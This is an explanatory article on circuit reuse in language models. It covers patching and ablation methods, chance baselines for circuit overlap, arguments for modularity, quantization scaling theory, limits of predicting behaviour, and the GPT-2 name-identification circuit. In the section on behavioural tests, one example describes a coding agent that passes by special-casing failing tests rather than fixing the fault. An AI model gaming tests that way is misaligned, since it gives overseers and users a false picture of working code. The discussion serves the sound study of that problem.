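# Reusable circuits in language models and how far they let us predict behaviour

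## What a circuit is and how researchers tell that one is reused

A circuit is a small subset of a neural network's internal parts, together with the connections between them, that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network by working out what its parts compute. In language models, they have traced circuits for recalling a country's capital, picking a year later than a given one, and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

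Knowing the circuit for a single task is not very useful on its own. Language models handle an enormous variety of text, and if every task had its own circuit, the full set would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, described this as the most pessimistic case. The hopeful alternative is that a model solves many tasks by reusing a limited number of circuits, so that someone who knew those circuits could work out what the model would do with an input nobody has tried. To test that idea, researchers have to find circuits, compare them, and decide what counts as the same circuit at work in two places, which is the step that causes the most confusion.

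### How a transformer predicts the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position and passes through every layer. Each layer computes updates from the running totals and adds them back in. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

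The updates come from two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each position up to it, and the match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets. The head then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. In "The Colosseum is in", a head at the word "in" might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and so bring information about the landmark to the position where the model predicts the next word.

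A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a much longer list of hidden units, called neurons, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

Since every update is an addition, the stream after layer ℓ is just a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

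Here h_0 is the vector for the input token, and each Attn term is a sum over the heads in that layer. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that acts roughly like multiplication by a constant for any fixed input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this sum as central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a model's computation into separate contributions. The sum also means that a head in an early layer can affect one near the end without anything in between passing the information on. A diagram of the model therefore has a connection from each component to every later one, and a circuit is a small piece of that diagram.

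Researchers choose what counts as a "part" of a circuit, and the choice matters a good deal for claims about reuse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports between 234 and 1,188 whole components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, in models of roughly two to four billion parameters. Two tasks may both depend on an MLP block while using different neurons inside it, and a circuit made of whole components would not show the difference.

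Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Features are the easiest parts to name, but the rebuilt activations are only approximate, so some of the original computation is lost.

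### Patching one activation at a time

An attention head may be highly active on a prompt without affecting the answer. Researchers test whether it has an effect by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they replace one internal activation with its value from another input and check whether the output changes.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The researcher picks a kind of activation to test, such as the outputs of the MLP blocks, and saves those outputs while running the model on the Louvre prompt. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, but replaces one MLP block's output with its saved Louvre value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. She checks how far the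 answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patched run for every other MLP block.

Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 4 lower on the Louvre prompt. If patching one block reduces the difference from 4 to 1, that is a change of 3 out of the 8 units between the two prompts, or about 38%.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this logit difference to probabilities because components add to logits more or less directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures, and different ways of altering the prompt, could lead to different interpretations. It recommends altering a prompt by swapping in similar tokens, as in the Colosseum and Louvre pair.

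The choice of prompts determines which parts of the model patching can identify. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would identify the parts that represent language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would identify the parts that select which fact to recall. Patching parts that do the same thing on both prompts, such as any that represent that the answer should be a place name, has no visible effect. Two tasks could therefore share parts that can't be found with either task's pair of prompts.

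The parts a researcher finds also depend on the direction of the swap. "Noising" puts an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run to see whether the answer breaks. "Denoising" puts a normal activation into the altered run to see whether the right answer comes back. Suppose part C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply their input. Noising finds all three parts, because spoiling any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other wrong. If input from either A or B is enough, noising finds only C and denoising finds all three.

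Either-or arrangements occur in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. When they disabled all the main heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. A researcher who looked only at that drop would have thought the main heads were unimportant.

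### Following a path between two parts

A patched head can change the answer directly, or by changing what later heads do, and activation patching cannot separate the two. Path patching can. It measures the effect of one part (the sender) on another (the receiver), using four runs of the model:

1. Run the Colosseum prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the Louvre prompt and store every activation.
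3. Run the Colosseum prompt with the sender's output replaced by its Louvre value and all other heads held at their Colosseum values. Record the values that now reach the receiver.
4. Run the Colosseum prompt once more, changing only the receiver, to the values just recorded. Let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Researchers usually start at the output and work backwards. They find the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that feed those heads, and so on until they can account for the behaviour. Wang et al. and Merullo et al. held only the attention heads fixed and let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" path in their circuits may run through MLP blocks. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives a stricter general version of the method. When several later parts use the same output, each gets its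 own copy, so researchers can alter any single path without changing the others.

### Attribution patching, a fast estimate

Exact patching takes one run for every part and every pair of prompts. That is manageable for a thousand components. For 350,208 neurons and a thousand prompts it comes to some 350 million runs. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

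In this formula, a is the part's activation on the prompt under study, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the output measure, for example the logit difference. The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes as the activation moves away from a. Multiplying this rate by the change in activation from a to a′ estimates the total change in M, and the estimate would be exact if M changed linearly with the activation. The method saves a great deal of computation because a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every part at once. *AtP* (2024) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every part on a pair of prompts.

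M rarely changes along a straight line. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. For one badly overestimated connection, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the patch was gradually applied, so the starting slope overestimated the full effect.

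In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) worked out where the error comes from. Its leading term is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. They found that the curvature comes mostly from the network downstream of the patched neuron, rather than from the nonlinear function inside it. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Dividing the size of the error term by the size of the estimate gives a warning score, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. One additional backward pass computes the missing term for any part with a bad score. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on a model with eight billion parameters.

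The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Many studies use a simpler improvement, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs; Li and Subramani used five. Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but a claim that a particular part matters is much safer after an exact patch or an ablation.

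### Switching parts off

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The obvious method sets the part's output to zero, which is an arbitrary value. Later parts may depend on a head's average output as a constant background, and removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average output over a set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what stays constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head's average over these sentences still carries the information that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name.

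Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call resample ablation, replaces the part's value with its value on one matched prompt, as noising does. This removes only what differs between the two prompts, and the replacement is a value the model actually produces. A drop in accuracy after counterfactual ablation therefore reflects the loss of one specific piece of information, whereas after zero ablation it may reflect the loss of anything the part contributed.

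Researchers use ablation to test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and whether it is sufficient. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running, and measure how much performance is lost. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything else and measure how much performance remains. Barez and colleagues define the necessity score as one minus the ratio of ablated to normal performance, and the sufficiency score as the ratio of circuit-only to normal performance.

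Faithfulness is close to sufficiency, but it measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's own behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than how well it does the task. In the Mary-and-John task, the full model preferred the right name by 3.56 logits on average. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found came within 0.46 logits of that when run alone, reproducing 87% of the effect. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often use the term more strictly, calling a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. They also report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

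A good score on these tests can still mislead. Removing any large set of parts hurts a model, so the drop in accuracy from removing a circuit should be compared with the drop from removing random parts. Li and Subramani ablated random sets with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, and counted only the damage beyond what those sets caused. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, likewise compared circuits with random ones. They also compared the circuit and the model on individual prompts, since a circuit can match the model's mean score while getting different prompts right. If the circuit and the model are equivalent, each should outscore the other about equally often.

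If a model has two independent ways to do a task, either one can look sufficient, and a researcher may find only one of them. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then comparing how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a deliberate search for sets that would make them differ found some that left the two scores as much as 3.09 logits apart, nearly the size of the whole effect, so the circuit was incomplete even though it was 87% faithful.

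### How much overlap to expect by chance

The simplest way to compare the circuits for two tasks is to count the parts they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Two circuits of 20 parts each that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or 0.33, even though half the parts of each circuit are shared.

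Studies use different denominators to calculate how much two circuits overlap. Merullo and colleagues reported that a circuit for comparing years overlapped by 22% with another task's circuit. They divided the four shared components by the 18 in the year-comparison circuit. The Jaccard index for that pair would be lower because its denominator also includes the components found only in the other circuit.

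Two circuits will share some parts by accident. Suppose each is a random selection of a fraction p of the model's parts. Any given part then falls in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². Dividing one by the other gives an expected index of about p/(2 − p):

| Share of parts in each circuit | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
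| 0.1% | 0.05% |

An index of 5% between two circuits that each hold a tenth of the parts is thus no evidence of reuse, since chance alone would give about the same figure. If each circuit holds only a thousandth of the parts, 5% is a hundred times what chance would give. Raw overlap figures for components and for neurons are comparable only if the circuits take up similar fractions of the model.

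Even this baseline is often too low for circuits made of components, because it treats all components as equally likely to be chosen. MLP blocks are few, and attribution methods often pick a large share of them whatever the task. Suppose a model has 28 layers, each with 24 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. If two circuits of 70 components each contain all 28 blocks and 42 heads chosen at random, they will share about 31 components and have an index of about 0.28, more than five times the figure in the table. A fair baseline therefore has to match the types of component as well as their number.

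### Shared parts, shared function and modules

"Reuse" can mean that two tasks use the same parts of a model, that those parts do the same job in both tasks, or that they form a unit researchers can remove or combine on its own. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and much of the disagreement about reusable circuits comes from treating evidence for the first as evidence for the third.

To show that two tasks use the same parts, a researcher needs two circuits that pass the causal tests above, and more overlap between them than a properly matched baseline would give. This doesn't show that the tasks share an algorithm, because some parts may be necessary for almost anything a model does. Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without ruling this out. One head appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B,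 but it sent nearly eight times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself, which is not a method for solving problems.

To show that a part has the same function in two tasks, researchers need evidence about what it does in each. For an attention head, they check which tokens it attends to, what it adds to the residual stream, and which later parts change when they patch it. These results can differ between tasks for the same head. Induction heads, for example, were first described in connection with repeated text. If "A B" has occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B". In the Mary-and-John circuit, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output instead served as a signal about where a repeated name had first appeared. A researcher who only counted shared parts would have recorded this as reuse and missed the difference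 in function.

Conversely, a low overlap between two tasks' lists of top parts is weak evidence against shared function, particularly in large models with many heads of each type. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads in GPT-2 XL for the Mary-and-John task and for a task about naming an object's colour, and found no head on both lists. Yet four of the ten Mary-and-John heads copied tokens to the output on both tasks, and another suppressed the token it attended to on both. These five heads had the same function in both tasks, though their importance differed.

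A module must also be something researchers can study, remove or combine largely on its own. Heads can do the same job in two tasks and still be so entangled with the rest of the model that removing them wrecks unrelated abilities. The natural test is to remove the supposed module and check a task that has no use for its job, which should remain more or less unharmed. Removing a shared module should damage both tasks that use it, so damage to those tasks doesn't show whether the module is separable from the rest of the model.

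Combination is a harder test to pass. A researcher takes a module identified in one task, activates it in another task or joins it to a different circuit, and predicts how the output will change. A correct prediction rules out the possibility that the parts only happened to be active in both places. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, however, patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

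## Why training might produce reusable modules, and what that would let us predict

A model would be easier to describe if its tasks shared modules, because a few modules can be combined to perform many tasks. Suppose a model has k operations, such as "find the capital of this country", "translate into French" and "give the first letter", and solves each task by running m of them in a row, with the output of one as the input to the next. There are k choices at each step, so there are k^m possible tasks. Ten operations in chains of three give 1,000 tasks, and 20 operations in chains of four give 160,000.

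A full catalogue of the model's circuits would need 160,000 entries if every task had its own circuit, but only 20 if the tasks shared modules. With shared modules, we would also need a way to tell which four a given prompt activates.

This saving depends on several assumptions. Tasks must break down into steps that other tasks also need. The model must use the same parts for a step in every task that needs it. Those parts must also work the same way whatever comes before and after them. If each module's behaviour depended on the module before it, a researcher would need about 400 descriptions instead of 20, and if it depended on the whole chain, she would again need 160,000. She must also be able to tell from a new prompt which modules the model will use.

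Tasks almost certainly share steps. The other assumptions are about what training does to a network, and they need separate support.

### Reasons to expect modules

Training might produce reusable modules because a model has a fixed number of parameters, and learning a step once and using it everywhere leaves more of them for other things. In the example with 1,000 tasks, separate circuits would need 3,000 copies of steps where ten would be enough. Sharing also speeds up learning, because every example that involves a step helps to train it, including examples from tasks too rare to teach the step by themselves.

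*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows how large this second effect can be in small networks trained on strings of bits. Each of four simple tasks was to compute the parity of a particular set of four bits, meaning whether it contained an odd or an even number of ones. A composite task was to compute the parity of all sixteen bits. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone.

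Part of the explanation is probably that a network can compute the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine them in its second, so it never has to learn a sixteen-bit parity directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite task. The task is also quite contrived, as the authors say. There is some evidence that real language models learn in the same order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on saved training checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. That fits with reuse, though models would probably learn easier tasks first anyway.

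Herbert Simon made an older argument, from outside machine learning, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble a watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption only undoes the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus completes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes about nine out of ten units. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption and takes about 4,000 times as long to produce a watch.

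Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, doesn't lose unfinished work to interruptions, so the figure of 4,000 doesn't apply to language models. But a complicated skill is still much easier to learn if its parts are useful on their own. The parity experiment is a clear example, since learning any of the simple tasks reduced the loss (the measure of prediction error that training minimises) before the network could do the composite task.

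Simon also expected such systems to be nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and subsystems interact weakly with each other. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, the cubicles in a room are at about the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how heat will move through the building.

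The counting argument needs something similar. A researcher can describe a module once only if the rest of the model affects it through a few summary quantities, such as the content of its input, and she can ignore how earlier parts produced them. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, thought Simon was a little optimistic about this, because connections that cut across subsystems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in general. A transformer can have many such connections, since each component can affect every later one directly, and any separation between modules has to come from training. Simon pointed out that we might largely fail to understand complex systems without this structure. The circuits that researchers have traced may therefore be unusually modular.

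Evolutionary biologists have studied when modular structure appears. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) starts from simulations, including ones of logic circuits and RNA structures, in which the goal changed over time but every new goal contained the same sub-problems. Under these "modularly varying goals", modular structure emerged spontaneously and evolution was much faster than under a constant goal. When the goal changes, a system with one module per sub-problem needs only a little rewiring.

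Language models train on a mixture of goals rather than one goal after another, and must get better at code without getting worse at French. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer biological counterpart, in which a single genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. Even if the goals don't change over time, modularity arises because it lets a new pattern appear without disturbing the old ones.

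Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make much the same argument about language models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They found that tasks which use the same brain network in people tend to share neurons in the models, and they suggest that interference between computations creates two pressures towards separation. First, a model predicting the last pages of a detective novel may need to handle motives, logic and bullet trajectories at once, and mixing their representations would degrade all three. Second, when unrelated computations share neurons during training, an update that improves one will tend to damage another. Both pressures are plausible, but we can't tell from the argument how strong they are compared with the advantages of sharing neurons.

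### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of a catalogue into a mathematical theory. They wanted to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. Their answer is that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out one algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't. The model learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which quanta are useful follows a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, with the most used quantum at k = 1, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction relies on it is

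p_k = k^-(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each prediction relies on just one quantum, and that learning the quantum reduces the loss on those predictions from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that rely on quanta the model hasn't learned yet. Replacing it with an integral from n to infinity gives

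L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^-α / (α ζ(α+1))

The part of the loss that the model can still remove thus falls as n^-α. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, and the removable loss falls as N^-α. If learning a quantum takes τ examples of it, a dataset of D examples is enough to learn every quantum for which D·p_k is at least τ, so the removable loss falls more slowly with data, as D^(−α/(α+1)). The loss curve looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

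Michaud and colleagues first checked this on an artificial dataset of 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and its average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. Because the data were built to suit the mechanism, this result shows only that the mechanism can work.

Their evidence from language models is much weaker. They measured an exponent of 0.083 for the first six models in the Pythia family, leaving out the seventh because it didn't fit the trend. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, reasoning that predictions made with the same parts of the model should have gradients that affect the same weights. Many of the groups made sense; one contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. An exponent of 0.083 implies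 a slope of about −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank, but they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

That margin greatly affects how long the catalogue would be. By the formula above, if α is 0.083, the thousand most used quanta cover about 46% of predictions, and the first million about 70%. If α is 0.24, as the measured slope would imply, the first thousand cover about 83%. So even if the theory is correct, we can't tell from the data whether a complete catalogue would be short. It would certainly have to include an enormous number of separate facts, and a few reusable operations would be a small part of it.

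On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Either most predictions use many quanta or learning isn't discrete at all, and the authors acknowledge that a smooth process could be the simpler explanation. They also acknowledge that they treat quanta as independent, although skills probably build on one another. Later evidence is mixed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a study that split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta theory predicts how loss falls with model size quite well but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which skills follow one another, as an alternative that seems closer to published results.

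A network can learn skills in clear jumps without having separate parts for each one. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) examines a similar set of parity tasks and compares a real network with an idealised one whose skills are completely separate. The two behave alike, even though the real network's skills aren't separate. The proposed explanation is that the network finishes learning a common skill long before it makes much progress on a rarer one, so the two hardly interact during training. The quantization theory therefore gives much stronger reason to expect discrete skills than removable modules.

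### Reasons to expect a tangle

The training loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss even if one keeps its computations in separate parts and the other mixes them. As Han and colleagues note, nothing in the loss penalises a model for using more neurons on an input. Any tendency towards separation must arise indirectly, through how separation affects learning.

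Limited capacity encourages a model to reuse a step, but it can also lead the model to store unrelated steps in the same neurons. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a model may need far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives features directions that overlap slightly. For example, three features can fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Turning one of them on with strength 1 then adds −0.5 to the reading of each of the others, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. But the features now share both dimensions, so removing one dimension damages several features at once.

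*On the creation of narrow AI* tested how separable skills are. The authors trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, removed the neurons that mattered least for one family, and briefly retrained what was left on that family's composite task. If the two families had used different neurons, the networks should have lost their ability on the other family. Often they kept some of it, even after the heaviest pruning from which the wanted skill could still be recovered. The amount of entanglement varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some networks were quite separable.

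They then continued training some networks on the wanted task, with an extra penalty on the total weight attached to each neuron, which encourages a network to use few neurons. After that, they could prune more heavily without losing the wanted skill, and could no longer recover the other family at any level of pruning. A cleanly separated solution was therefore possible, but ordinary training had not favoured it. This counts against the idea that modules emerge on their own, but suggests that changing how models are trained could produce them.

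The researchers pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for predicting Python code, then retrained it on Python for a while. Removing randomly chosen parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no set of "Python neurons" that a simple importance score could find.

The experiment rules out the most convenient possibility, that a researcher could remove a skill by deleting its neurons, but it doesn't show that the model has no modules. Python is a broad domain that draws on grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge, so it may not correspond to any module. The retraining could have rebuilt what random pruning destroyed. The authors also used a simple pruning method and say that a more sophisticated one might do better. And since features are typically spread over many neurons, a module made of features could exist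 without being confined to particular neurons.

### What behaviour leaves open

Looking inside a model can help us predict its behaviour because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour on every prompt we test, which makes extrapolating from those prompts unreliable. For example, a model that has memorised all sums of two-digit numbers and a model that carries digits properly will get the same score on two-digit addition, but very different scores on three-digit addition.

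Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, made this point precise for systems that choose between actions. They assume that the system acts as if it had a model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the environment where people have observed the system, and that the system picks the action with the best predicted outcome. They then ask what an observer can conclude about the choices the system will make after the environment changes.

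Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the observed population, treatment 1 gives a good outcome in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. Suppose all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The paper describes two world models that match the original data exactly. Their equations imply that under one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Even with unlimited data from the original population, an observer couldn't tell which model the AI has, or which treatment it would choose for patients taking the drug.

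The general result is a condition that an observer can calculate from behaviour. If it holds, she can rule out at least one action in the new environment (weak predictability). Strong predictability means ruling out every action but one. If the condition fails, there are always two world models that fit everything she has seen but disagree about the best action. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in the old data.

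This limit applies to data from the original environment. A researcher could settle the question by giving the second drug to some patients and watching what the AI does. Looking inside the system is useful when there are too many possible changes to test or when testing them is dangerous. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher could read the world model from the system's internals, and a language model may not be a consistent optimiser.

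Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, start from the same difficulty and recommend more careful testing of behaviour. In one of their examples, two coding agents try to fix a bug and both pass every test, but one has written special cases for the tests that were failing, while the other has corrected the underlying fault. Pass rates can't distinguish the agents, but inspecting their edits or changing the environment in a controlled way can. Cherep et al. regard interpretability as complementary, but say that claims about causes inside a system are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments and tasks.

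This is a serious problem for circuits, because studying internals also involves extrapolation. A researcher who finds a digit-carrying circuit on two-digit sums has learned something she couldn't have learned from a test score. But she still has to assume that the model will use the same circuit on three-digit sums, and that no other part of the model will override it. Such assumptions have many more chances to fail when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a changing environment. Circuits do have the advantage of suggesting where to test. If the circuit has no obvious way to handle a carry across three digits, she can start with sums that require one.

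### Four kinds of prediction

Claims that circuits help with prediction can mean quite different things. Circuits might help us predict the effect of a change inside a model, how the model will behave on new inputs or a new task, or how a new model will behave.

The most modest claim is a prediction of what will happen if a researcher removes part of the circuit or changes its activation on a task she has already studied. Merullo and colleagues made such a prediction across two tasks when they altered a few heads in one task and expected later heads to respond as they did in the other. A correct prediction is good evidence of cause and effect inside the model, but little evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, when nobody is adjusting the heads.

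Predicting success on new inputs means forecasting which answers an unmodified model will get right on a familiar task. The new inputs may resemble the old ones or differ in a systematic way, as three-digit sums differ from two-digit ones. The forecast has to be more accurate than simpler predictors, such as the model's average accuracy or its confidence in its answer. It doesn't strictly require a correct causal account, since an internal signal can help predict failure without contributing to it.

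If the counting argument is right, knowing a model's modules should let us predict its behaviour on new tasks. A researcher who knew the modules for "find the capital" and "translate into French" could predict how a model handles a request that needs both, including the mistakes it will make. She would need to know what each module does, how the modules connect, and when the model uses them. Correct predictions would be the best evidence for a short catalogue of modules, because she could make them without first tracing a circuit for the new task.

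Researchers can use circuits to predict a new model's behaviour only if the same modules reappear in models with different sizes, data or starting weights. The quantization theory suggests another approach, based on estimating how often a skill would be useful in the training text. If a skill helps with one token in ten million and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the model should acquire the skill after about ten billion tokens, if it has the capacity. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills, so the forecast depends on the amount of unique text. Researchers would have to measure both the skill's frequency and the number of examples it requires, and a tenfold error in either would shift the forecast tenfold.

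## One circuit traced in two tasks: names and coloured objects in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues made circuit reuse a research question by comparing two tasks in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The models were already old when the study came out in 2023, and the version it used could do only one of the two tasks reliably. The study is still worth following closely because the researchers worked out what the main heads do in each task, as well as counting the heads the tasks share.

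They began with the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had traced it in GPT-2 Small a year earlier. The circuit includes induction heads, probably the simplest example of a part that models use on many kinds of text.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how an induction head continues a repeated pattern with the help of another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and has now reached "Ada" again, and treat each name as one token:

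1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head copies in information about the token before it. The residual stream at that position now records that "Ada" came just before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the output, which raises its logit.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify them by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence and raises that token's logit.

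They also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence from 34 models was strong and causal for small models made only of attention heads, but mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence from larger models. Researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This shows that induction heads matter well beyond toy models, though a single artificial task can't show how much of in-context learning depends on them.

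Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out how training produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that only three account for the head's emergence.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The name circuit in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads of seven types. Together they find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. With "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are these:

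1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add its position to the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. They attend to "went", because a previous-token head has recorded there that "John" came before it.
2. At the final "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence. It changes the queries of the mover heads, so that they attend less to "John".
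3. The mover heads, also at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
4. Two negative mover heads do the opposite of the mover heads and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reduces the model's loss when it would otherwise be confidently wrong.

They tested these descriptions separately. To check that mover heads copy, they passed names through the heads' weights alone. The name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check what the duplicate-token and induction heads contribute, they patched in outputs from sentences where the repeated name had first appeared in a different position. This reduced the logit difference almost as much as patching the inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had very little effect, so these early heads mostly pass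 on where the repeated name first appeared rather than which name it was.

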